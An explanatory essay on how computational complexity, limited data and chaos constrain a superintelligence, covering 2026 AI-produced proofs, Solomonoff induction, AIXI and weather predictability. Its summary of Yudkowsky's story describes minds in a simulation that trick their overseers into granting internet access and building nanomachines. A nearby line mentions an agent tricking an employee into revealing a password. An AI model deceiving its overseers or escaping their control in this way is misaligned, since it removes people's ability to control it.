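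Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments rather than only deciding whether one exists. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. Take three variables and the clauses "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. If the clauses had no variable in common, a computer could count the solutions to each separately and multiply the counts, which takes much less computation for large problems, but both clauses contain B.

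The method gradually changes the problem until it splits. It replaces B in the second clause with a blend of (1−T) parts B and T parts C, where the algorithm can choose T. At T = 0 this is the original problem. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "C or C", which no longer mentions B. There are then three ways to satisfy "A or B" and one way to satisfy "C or C", so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Between these points, the total is 5 − 2T, a straight line. An algorithm can use the line's height and slope at T = 1 to calculate its value at T = 0, which is the answer, 5.

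In larger problems the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm needs several values of T at which the variables separate into small groups. The groups never separate completely, so the algorithm also has to go through a limited set of summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. Finding the slopes is most of the difficulty, because the problem splits at the chosen value of T but not at nearby values. OpenAI's proof shows how to do all this in well under 2^n steps once n is large enough.

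Researchers had shown that if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was true, hundreds of other problems had no algorithm faster than some bound. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of these bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. The weaker bounds rely on a conjecture from 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this conjecture, since they lower the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of n.

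The saving is so small that translating one problem into another can erase it. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives an example. The new algorithms speed up the search for a small set of nodes that touches every link in a network. If the chosen nodes must also form one connected piece, the obvious translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables instead of n, and the extra factor of log n cancels the gain.

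### Why the new 3-SAT algorithm has no practical use

The proven running time of both algorithms is 2 to the power of C × n × (log log n)/√(log n), where C is a constant. The fraction (log log n)/√(log n) shrinks towards zero very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.38 for 10^80 variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. If C were 3, the exponent for 10^80 variables would be 1.15n, and either algorithm would be slower than trying every assignment. Dias and Lima calculate that with C = 3, it would become faster than trying every assignment at about 10^126 variables.

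The actual constants are less favourable. Majdoddin (2026) reports in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, according to Anthropic's paper, its bound beats trying all assignments only when the logarithm of the number of clauses exceeds 8,000, which means the number of clauses has more than 2,400 digits. Majdoddin also found ways to improve the algorithm and compared it with the best older methods, which are much faster than trying all assignments. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out when OpenAI's algorithm starts to do anything other than try every assignment.

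| Algorithm and comparison | Smallest size at which it helps |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's, against trying all assignments (its own paper) | A number of clauses with over 2,400 digits |
| Anthropic's, against the best older methods (Majdoddin's estimate) | 2^(2.2×10^12) variables |
| Majdoddin's improved version, against the best older methods | 2^(8.6×10^9) variables |
| The improved version on easier problems with one clause per variable | About 2^420 clauses, or 10^126 |
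| OpenAI's, before it stops trying every assignment (Szeider) | 2^131071 variables and clauses |

Majdoddin proved that a broad class of algorithms built on Anthropic's design cannot beat the older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. No computer could store a problem that large, so further tuning won't help much, and a useful algorithm would need a different idea.

That doesn't exclude one. A simpler refutation appeared within a month of the announcements, as Cook (2026) noted in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, and mathematicians have only begun to study the techniques. Similarly, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical uses for 372 results that OpenAI had released on 6 October, but expected that people who understood the ideas would find some.

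### Faster algorithms, and proofs that nothing faster exists

One result in that release was a faster way to multiply matrices, square tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n^3 operations for two n-by-n matrices. Volker Strassen found in the late 1960s that n^2.81 is enough, and over the following decades others lowered the exponent to about 2.37. The exponent can't go below 2, because a computer has to write down all n^2 entries of the answer, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

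OpenAI's October method brought the exponent down to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November the company released a proof that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by this proof than by the value of the exponent. He had never expected proving that the exponent must exceed 2 to be much easier than proving that P differs from NP.

For two matrices with a million rows and a million columns, the exponents give these numbers of operations, leaving out constant factors:

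| Exponent | Operations | Time at 10^15 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (school method) | 10^18 | 17 minutes |
| 2.81 (Strassen) | 7×10^16 | 70 seconds |
| 2.37 (best before October 2026) | 1.7×10^14 | 0.17 seconds |
| 2.25 (now proved optimal) | 3.2×10^13 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 (what many researchers expected) | 10^12 | 0.001 seconds |

At this size, the new theorem therefore means that a superintelligence needs about 32 times the computation that many experts had thought would be enough. In the table, the new method is about five times better than the previous record. But methods with low exponents tend to have large constant factors, so the table doesn't show how fast they would run on a real computer.

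OpenAI also settled how many operations it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method from the 1960s takes about N log N operations for N measurements. Aaronson reports that circuits that only add numbers and multiply them by constants can do it in close to N√(log N) operations, and that there is a proof that they can't do it in fewer. For a billion measurements, this is about five and a half times fewer operations than the standard method, ignoring constant factors.

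On the same day, an OpenAI algorithm removed a supposed limit on linear programming. Linear programming means finding the best plan that satisfies a list of linear constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply 50 shops from five warehouses. Polynomial-time algorithms had existed since 1979, but the proved bounds on their number of steps depended partly on how many digits the prices and quantities had. For decades nobody knew whether there was a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Companies were already solving linear programs with millions of variables, so the practical effect may be small.

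The result closest to P versus NP came on 23 November, three days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the entries of a matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger matrices have many more terms, but the two still differ only in the determinant's minus signs. Those signs allow terms to cancel, so computers can calculate the determinant of a large matrix quickly. Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be calculated with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

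Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), where Ω hides a constant factor. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2^n, which is about what the best known method takes. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound for a million-by-million matrix would be only about n^2.4. The theorem therefore settles a question about very large matrices, but not how hard the permanent is to compute at sizes anyone would use.

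Computer scientists had long seen Valiant's conjecture as a warm-up for proving that P differs from NP. Aaronson had been 97% confident that they differ. He lowered this to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and raised it to 96% after the new proofs. He gave the last figure on 24 November and wrote the next day that he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off.

Results in 2026 showed that experts had overestimated some limits on computation and underestimated others. They had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was false, and many had expected matrix multiplication to be easier than it is. A conjectured limit, even one that has stood for decades, is therefore weaker evidence of what a superintelligence could not do than a theorem is. However, none of these results made an NP-hard problem easy.

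### Limits on approximation and on quantum computers

An agent that cannot find the best solution might accept one that is nearly as good. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns the limits of this approach. It is about networks whose nodes each need a colour. Every link has a rule that, for each colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from networks where every colouring breaks nearly all of them.

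A proof in OpenAI's October release implies that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee better approximations for a wide range of problems than people can already compute. Lean has checked the proof, but Aaronson, who discusses it in an early version of his post, wrote the day after the release that hardly any human had yet understood it.

One of these problems is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that, for any network, achieves on average at least 87.8% of the maximum. The new theorem means that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. But the 87.8% guarantee also means that even the best division has at most about 14% more links between the groups than the 1995 method gives on average. A superintelligence therefore has little room to improve on this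 task, mainly because people can already get close to the maximum.

Quantum computers do not get round such limits by trying all solutions at once. For an unstructured search through 2^n possibilities, the best quantum method needs about 2^(n/2) steps. Much larger gains are possible on problems with special structure, such as factoring large numbers. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture in 2009 about problems without such structure. It implies that for yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits, a quantum computer needs at most polynomially fewer look-ups than an ordinary one on most strings.

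The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an internal Claude model, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. The link to quantum computing has three steps:

- If a quantum algorithm looks at the string T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T.
- The new theorem shows that, unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value.
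- An ordinary computer can therefore look up that bit, fix its value in the polynomial, and repeat. After a modest number of look-ups the polynomial is nearly constant, and the computer knows roughly how likely the quantum algorithm was to answer "yes".

The proof rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most specialists already doubted. Aaronson points out that it does not apply to factoring or to simulations of physics and chemistry, though some commentators took it to mean that quantum computers would never be much better than ordinary ones.

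### How much NP-hardness limits a superintelligence

Raye writes that if P differs from NP, "that holds for every possible reasoner". Planning, scheduling and simulation often involve searching exponentially many possibilities, and a cleverer mind cannot change how hard a problem is in the worst case. Faster hardware doesn't help much either if the only method is to try all 2^n assignments, because a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables in the same time.

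NP-hardness would be a severe limit if agents had to solve the worst cases exactly. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but an agent usually needs to solve only the cases it meets. Engineers routinely check chip designs by turning them into formulas with over a million variables and running a program for problems like 3-SAT. The program can exploit the regular structure of chip designs, but it may get stuck on a formula with a few hundred variables that somebody has designed to be difficult.

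Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, but their program ruled out nearly all of the routes without examining each one.

An agent can also change the problem, as when a thief who cannot break a cipher tricks an employee into revealing the password.

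Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that NP-hardness doesn't by itself reduce an AI's advantage over humans, because humans face the same limits. Branwen adds that extra hardware and more efficient programs still help, and that a small advantage in planning may be enough to win a competition, as it can be in chess.

Some problems resist these workarounds. Finding the largest group of people in a social network who all know one another is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing even a very rough approximation. Whether complexity protects anything from a superintelligence therefore depends on the task and on whether the agent could reach its goal some other way. Raye seems to agree that the limits leave plenty of room, since he thinks better use of existing computers could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge.

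Complexity matters most where people choose hard problems on purpose, as in encryption. A cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key, so NP-hardness is not enough to make it safe, because it concerns only the worst case. Factoring, whose difficulty protects much internet traffic, is probably not NP-hard. A proof that P differs from NP would therefore leave open whether an AI could break the ciphers in use.

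There is some evidence that AI can weaken encryption. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack on two encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack weakens the underlying mathematics only slightly, and Anthropic says it poses no risk to current security. Basu and Sabin wrote in late November that no AI had publicly broken a widely used modern cipher. Aaronson, citing several sources, is "virtually certain" that AI companies have unpublished results on cryptography, but much less sure what they are.

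## How much can be learned from very little data

An agent needs observations no matter how much computing power it has. How many it needs depends on how much it can learn from each one. Some people think a superintelligence could learn far more from a few pictures than any human scientist could. The best-known argument for this is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

The story is set in a world where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as a string of bits. The string nearly repeats every 32 bits and again every 16,384, which suggests a picture with 512 columns. After seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, the flickering stops.

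Physicists spend ten years on this one picture. Some conclude that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and others that it is a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. When a second picture arrives, its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory. The physicists can see from the third picture how movements speed up or slow down, so they correct their equations. Later pictures look much as they expected.

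It turns out that these people live in a computer simulation, and that the senders are slow and not very bright. The people talk them into providing internet access, study their science and trick someone into mixing the ingredients for tiny machines. All this takes half a billion years inside the simulation and three days outside it. Humanity is playing the part of the superintelligence. (Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* gives a similar message from the stars a very different outcome.)

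Yudkowsky also thinks that a superintelligence in the real world would seriously consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, after seeing three webcam frames of a falling apple, although it might still rank Newton's theory higher. A single frame might be enough if it showed how grass bends under its own weight.

### Counting evidence in bits

Yudkowsky has in mind an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule. Such an agent gives every hypothesis a probability before it sees any data, called the *prior*. After each observation it compares how well the hypotheses predicted what happened. For two hypotheses A and B, the rule is:

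new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the observation if A is true) / (probability of the observation if B is true)

Suppose that one of a billion equally likely hypotheses is true, and that each predicts a definite answer to any yes-or-no question. If half of them predict "yes", either answer eliminates 500 million. A second question that splits the rest evenly leaves 250 million. About a million hypotheses remain after ten such questions, about a thousand after 20, and one after 30. Each answer provides one *bit* of information, so identifying the true hypothesis takes 30 bits.

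Most questions are less informative. *Less Evidence is Better*, a University of Pittsburgh teaching page, gives the formula. If the answer is "yes" with probability p and "no" with probability q, it provides −p log₂ p − q log₂ q bits on average, which is highest when p and q are both a half. For a number between 1 and 100, asking whether it is prime yields 0.81 bits, while asking whether it is divisible by 7 yields 0.58. The same arithmetic shows how many observations it would take to find one hypothesis in a billion:

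| Kind of observation | Bits from each | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the hypotheses predict "yes" | 1 | 30 |
| A tenth of them predict "yes" | 0.47 | About 64 |
| Half predict "yes", but the instrument is wrong a quarter of the time | 0.19 | About 160 |
| All the hypotheses predict the same answer | 0 | No number is enough |

Thirty bits is less than four letters of ordinary computer text, and a picture holds millions of bits. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much an agent can learn from each bit. It cannot expect one more bit to remove over half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. But he argues that this limit is far above anything human scientists have achieved.

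### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The example of a billion hypotheses assumes somebody has already listed them and given them equal priors. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that needs no such list. Sterkenburg (2026) explains and criticises the method in *Solomonoff Induction*. Every hypothesis is a computer program that predicts a string of data, and the agent considers all possible programs. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the starting weight. As data come in, programs that predict badly lose weight, and the agent predicts the next bit by a weighted vote.

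Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. A Python program can print zeros forever in two short lines, but printing ten zeros and then switching to ones takes several more. If those extra lines add 200 bits, the longer program starts with 2^200 times less weight, so the agent confidently expects another zero. If the next symbol is a one, however, the short program is ruled out.

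Suppose every program makes definite predictions and the data come from a program of L bits. The vote can then be wrong at most L times, however long the data go on. Each time it is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight have made a mistake and drop out, so the total weight at least halves. That total starts at 1 or less and can never fall below 2^(−L), because the true program never drops out. Sterkenburg gives a more general version for hypotheses that predict probabilities.

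If an 8,000-bit (one-kilobyte) program could generate a whole video, the ideal predictor would get at most 8,000 bits of it wrong. Three pictures of the size in Yudkowsky's story contain 12.6 million bits, so the idea that very little data might be enough is not absurd.

Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could describe its surroundings, including how they respond to its actions and what reward it receives. It weights the programs as Solomonoff did, finds the course of action with the highest expected reward, takes the first step and updates the weights. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper bound on how efficiently any intelligence could learn from data. The bound applies to average reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, so a more specialised agent may do better than AIXI in a particular environment.

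### What three frames of an apple show

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the apple claim. On titotal's reading, an agent with no other knowledge would put Newtonian gravity near the top of its list of hypotheses after seeing three frames, and would consider general relativity fairly likely after seeing one picture of an apple and one of grass.

titotal concedes quite a lot. The laws of physics are short, and the first few pictures rule out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turns a little as it drops, spots in the middle of its image shift more than spots near the rim, and some disappear round the side. From that an agent could work out that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions. With a third frame it could see that the apple is speeding up. Later frames mostly confirm what it has already learned.

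Gravity is harder to see. According to Newton, any two masses attract each other with a force of Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a very small constant. Two 100-gram apples with 50 centimetres between their centres attract each other with a force of about 2.7×10^-12 newtons, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that distance because they forgot to divide by the apple's mass.) If a pixel covers half a millimetre, the movement is a few millionths of a pixel. A light breeze pushes on the apples with billions of times more force than their gravitational attraction.

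The camera does record that things fall in the same direction at the same rate. But several rules predict this, and calculations from the Earth's mass and radius show how little they differ:

| Rule | What else it requires | Change in the apple's acceleration over a one-metre drop |
|---|---|---|
| Everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate | Nothing | None |
| The camera is in a rocket with its engine running | A rocket | None |
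| Newtonian gravity | An unseen body 6×10^25 times as heavy as the apple, centred 6,400 km below it | 3 parts in 10 million |
| General relativity | The same body, and a spacetime that it curves | As for Newton, with a correction of about one part in a billion |

None of these differences would be visible in a webcam video. When two hypotheses give the same probability to every pixel, the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1 and the odds do not change. More frames of falling apples won't help, so the agent has only its prior, which favours the simplest rule. titotal concludes that an agent would need experiments that isolate one cause at a time, such as Henry Cavendish's measurement of the gravitational pull between lead balls.

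titotal did not run a simulation or test an AI. The post shows readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software behind them includes neither Newton's law nor Einstein's, so nobody could correctly deduce either theory from them. This proves that a realistic picture of an apple need not depend on how gravity works. It doesn't establish how much information is in a photograph of a real apple, which is what Yudkowsky was writing about.

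### How long is the hypothesis?

Some readers defended Yudkowsky. One pointed out that Newton's theory and Einstein's agree about everyday objects, so an agent choosing between them must ask which is simpler, and people may find Newton's simpler only because they learn it first. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols, and that anybody writing a program to simulate a falling apple would use constant acceleration instead of either theory. The defender replied that this confuses a short theory with one that is easy to calculate with. Solomonoff's weights depend only on a program's length, not on how long it takes to run.

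titotal eventually agreed that general relativity could be the simpler theory for someone who knew as much as Einstein did about light and electromagnetism, but an agent with three pictures doesn't have that knowledge.

Another defender argued that the fundamental laws of physics would probably fit into less than a kilobyte of Python, while an image may hold a couple of megabytes, over a thousand times as much. An agent close to AIXI would therefore seem to have far more data than it needs to infer those laws.

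A theory's length should be compared with the number of bits it saves in describing the image, not with the size of the image. Most of the image data describes the colouring of one apple, the background and random camera noise, none of which general relativity predicts. If general relativity takes 1,000 more bits to state than "everything accelerates downwards" and predicts the pixels no better, it ends up with 2^1000 times less weight, whether the image is one megabyte or a hundred.

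The defenders' best response is that the light in the picture carries more information than the fall does. Shadows show where the light comes from. Coloured fringes at the edge of the apple show that the lens bends some colours more than others, and water drops on the apple's skin bend light too. An agent might infer the laws of electromagnetism from these clues, and then special relativity. Or it might recognise the spectrum of a hot object, which started physicists on the way to quantum theory.

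titotal replied that a webcam does not record a spectrum. It stores three numbers for each pixel, the amounts of light that pass through a red, a green and a blue filter, and many different spectra produce the same three numbers. The agent would not know what the filters were, or even that light has a frequency. One defender agreed that this makes the problem much harder.

Another defender described how an alien programmer, from a universe with different physics, could at least discover that the picture shows a three-dimensional scene:

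- The data nearly repeat every three numbers and again after a longer interval, which suggests a grid with three values in each cell.
- Neighbouring cells have similar values, so a short program might produce something close to the picture.
- A program that traces straight rays from a point to a few simple shapes reproduces the apple's shading better, for its length, than one that paints a flat red disc.

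The ray-tracing program needs geometry but no physics, so it is a good argument that an agent could find the third dimension, but not that it could find gravity. A critic objected that the defender already knew the answer and was choosing steps that led to it. Another critic gave the example of a file of measurements from a machine. Anyone can find patterns in the file and compress it, but without documentation they may be unable to tell whether a number is a temperature or a distance.

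That example points to a larger problem with the kilobyte estimate. To predict pixels, a hypothesis needs *bridge rules*, which specify how the laws of a world produce what the observer sees. These would have to cover the webcam's lens, sensor, file format and location, and the fact that it is on a planet with apples. One critic argued that bridge rules make up most of the hypothesis. AIXI penalises every bit equally, so it might well prefer a world with stranger laws and a simpler connection to the camera.

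The defender guessed that a megabyte would be enough for the bridge rules, and that an agent might need a gigabyte of video instead of three frames. Nobody has measured either figure. If the guess of a megabyte is right, three frames are probably too few. The frames in Yudkowsky's story take up 1.6 megabytes before compression, and ordinary compression might reduce them to well under one megabyte. A program that stored the compressed pixels would then be shorter than one containing the true laws and all the bridge rules. With hours of varied video, the program containing the true laws could be shorter, because it includes the laws only once and uses them for every frame.

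### Considering a theory, ranking it first and relying on it

The two sides are also arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, while titotal mostly asks whether it would rank the theory near the top of its hypotheses. An agent might do either without having good enough evidence to rely on the theory.

An ideal Solomonoff predictor considers every computable hypothesis, including general relativity, before it sees the first frame. A real agent can examine only a limited number of ideas, so much of the difficulty is in thinking of the right one. Yudkowsky notes that mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces long before Einstein needed it. A superintelligence that had explored a lot of mathematics could also have the equations ready, so this part of his claim is plausible.

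The frames don't favour the theory over constant acceleration, so the agent could rank it first only if its prior already favoured it, for instance because the theory explained something about the light that simpler rules left out.

A theory can be correct even when there is too little evidence to justify relying on it. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must have had a lot of evidence to be so confident of general relativity before anyone had tested it. Picking one theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky thinks Einstein needed most of his evidence just to arrive at the right equations. A commenter replied that most theorists feel sure of their theories and are wrong, so Einstein may have been lucky.

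How much evidence an agent needs also depends on what it wants to do. To catch the apple, it can rely on constant acceleration without knowing its cause. To build a satellite navigation system, it needs relativity, or the errors would grow by about ten kilometres a day.

### Limits of the ideal predictor

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a string one bit at a time, always adding the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability (or either bit, if the probabilities are equal). The predictor never learns to predict this string, but another program could predict it perfectly, because the string follows a definite rule. So every real agent, however intelligent, must fail to learn some computable patterns.

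The proof uses a string designed to defeat one particular predictor, and there is no reason to expect such strings in nature. The amount of computation the search requires is a more practical problem. There are about 2^8000 programs of up to a kilobyte, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could try only a negligible fraction of them. Any real agent has to find good theories by a more efficient method than trying every program.

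Human physicists found physical laws without trying every program. One defender suggested that a superintelligence could likewise build rough models of what it saw, then look for simple laws, perhaps with some symmetry, that would produce them. It would not have to simulate an apple atom by atom. This may well work, but AIXI's guarantees would no longer apply. Genewein and colleagues say that some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. They also suggest that training a large model on internet data roughly approximates the same ideal.

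The weights are another weak point because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. Neth contrasts "natural" computers, on which all zeros is the simplest continuation, with "gruesome" ones, on which ten zeros followed by ones is simpler. Any general-purpose language can imitate another using a translation program, so the lengths differ by at most the size of the translator. With enough data, this fixed difference stops mattering.

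The choice of language may matter a great deal for three frames. If the translator took a few thousand bits, that choice could shift the odds by as much as a large part of the laws of physics. Sterkenburg points out that two languages can differ by any amount on a given string. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff essentially solved the problem of learning from experience, but they also accept that the choice matters for short strings. They think prior knowledge reduces the problem, but this does not help an agent that has none.

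Neth adds that different versions of the ideal predictor come to agree as data accumulate, but nobody can run them, and the approximations people can run do not always come to agree. Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies a preference for simplicity. The guarantee on errors holds for any hypothesis with a positive weight, whether or not the weights favour short programs, so it cannot show that the world is likely to be simple.

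AIXI has a further difficulty, because what it observes depends on what it does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a bad prior can mislead it forever. For example, an agent that starts out almost certain, but wrong, that opening a particular door leads to disaster never opens it and so never discovers the mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can reduce the problem. For instance, the agent can sometimes pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as though it were true.

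Exploration is risky when mistakes are permanent. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter shows that no single agent can learn to do as well in every environment as an agent that knew that environment from the start. If one of two indistinguishable doors leads to lasting reward and the other to lasting loss, intelligence doesn't help an agent choose.

### Two contests with unknown data

In 2022 a member of the LessWrong forum set up a small test of whether people, with their limited computing power, could do anything like what the story describes. *Contest: An Alien Message* gave readers a file of about 17 kilobytes and two weeks to find the process that had generated it, and they finished in two days.

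One reader worked out that the file was a list of 2,095 numbers in a standard computer format. The list began with 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05, and another reader noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones, as 0.65 is half of 1.3. Others came in pairs of opposite sign, such as −1.15 and 1.15. A program of about 15 lines reproduced the file exactly. It takes two numbers x and y from the list and adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end, or halves a number if the values get too large.

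The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but admitted in *Alien Message Contest: Solution* that the puzzle had been too easy. The number format was familiar, and the file contained every number the process had produced, whereas a webcam records only a small part of what happens in front of it. The solvers also knew that a short program could generate the file. They had to find a law, but needed almost no bridge rules to connect it to the data.

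A follow-up, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, again asked for a short program that generated a file. Its author would have been "shocked" if anyone had solved it, and thought it would show that people find it very hard to work out even fairly simple programs from their output. A superintelligence would presumably do much better, but we can't tell from the contests how much better.

### Starting with what people already know

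titotal accepts that no real AI would have to start from two or three pictures. The people in Yudkowsky's story don't start from nothing either. Before the stars flicker they already have mathematics, physics and a world of their own to compare with the pictures. Later they read the senders' scientific papers and learn more from the experiments than the senders had.

Knowing physics makes the same three frames much more informative. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames per second. Under the Earth's gravity, the distance an object falls from one frame to the next increases by 1.1 centimetres each time. If the increase is 22 pixels in the video, each pixel must cover half a millimetre, and the agent can calculate the apple's size. An agent that didn't know the strength of gravity could not tell from the fall whether it was watching a small apple nearby or a large one further away.

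An AI trained on much of the internet would already know the textbook laws of physics, so it would not need to rediscover gravity from a video. It would more often lack particular facts, such as the password to a server or the effect of a new drug on the liver. Some of these facts leave traces in existing data, and a superintelligence might find traces that everyone else has missed. If a fact has left no trace, the agent has to gather new data to learn it.

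## Why chaotic systems resist prediction

An agent cannot measure the future, so it has to calculate it from measurements of the present. In a chaotic system, small errors in those measurements grow exponentially, and the predictions soon fail. This happens even if the system follows exact laws with no randomness, as Laplace imagined.

### The prediction horizon

After a time t, an initial error in a chaotic system grows to roughly the initial error × e^(λt). The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the agent can tolerate, which happens at the *prediction horizon*:

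t = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

A small error in a chaotic system doubles about every (ln 2)/λ, where λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. If the agent makes its initial error a thousand times smaller, it can predict further ahead by (ln 1000)/λ, which is only about ten doubling times because 2^10 is 1,024.

Suppose the error in predicting a drifting buoy's position doubles every day, and the agent needs to know the position to within a kilometre.

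| Initial error | Days until the error reaches 1 km |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | 10 |
| 1 millimetre | 20 |
| 1 micrometre | 30 |
| The width of an atom | 43 |

Each additional ten days of prediction requires instruments a thousand times better. Heninger and Johnson point out that errors also arise because theories are approximate, computers round numbers, and no system is completely isolated from its surroundings.

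### Pinball and the size of an atom

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that no mind can do very well at some tasks. Heat and quantum effects make the exact motion of atoms uncertain. If chaos quickly amplifies this uncertainty to a visible size, more intelligence cannot make the prediction accurate.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly this happens in a simplified machine, where a ball bounces without friction between three discs. Each disc has radius R, and the gap between discs is L.

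- Suppose the ball hits a disc a small distance d to one side of the predicted point. The disc is curved, so the angle of its surface there differs by at least d/R.
- Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball leaves at least 2d/R away from the predicted direction.
- By the time it reaches the next disc, it is at least 2Ld/R off course.

Suppose a ball bounces between discs that have a radius of 2 centimetres and are separated by gaps of 5 centimetres. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's predicted path by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to at least 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of one might miss it.

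Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. Under this principle, the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less certain its speed becomes. But the principle is much less restrictive for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, it allows a precision of about 10^-17 metres, ten million times finer than an atom. That would raise the limit on prediction from 12 bounces to around 22. In a real machine, even 12 is an overestimate because the surfaces are uneven. Heninger's figure is therefore too strict as a theoretical limit, but his argument still holds because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

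Small outside disturbances also limit prediction. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not answer, cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that the gravitational pull of one electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the paths of gas molecules unpredictable after about 50 collisions. For perfect billiard balls, the gravitational pull of people standing near the table would have the same effect after six or seven collisions.

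These calculations put low limits on how far ahead anyone can predict exact paths in very simple systems. Weather, brains and societies are more complicated, so only measurements and simulations can show how far ahead they can be predicted.

### How far ahead anyone could forecast the weather

In 2019 Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that day-to-day forecasts are useful up to about ten days ahead, compared with seven days three decades earlier. To estimate what better measurements could add, they ran a leading European forecasting model ten times from each of six dates. In one set of runs, the starting conditions differed by as much as the uncertainty in present measurements. In another set, they differed by a tenth as much, which extended the forecasts by up to five days.

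Even the nearly identical runs disagreed after 15 days. One showed mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. In fact, northern Europe had the cold spell, and temperatures in most of the United States were close to normal.

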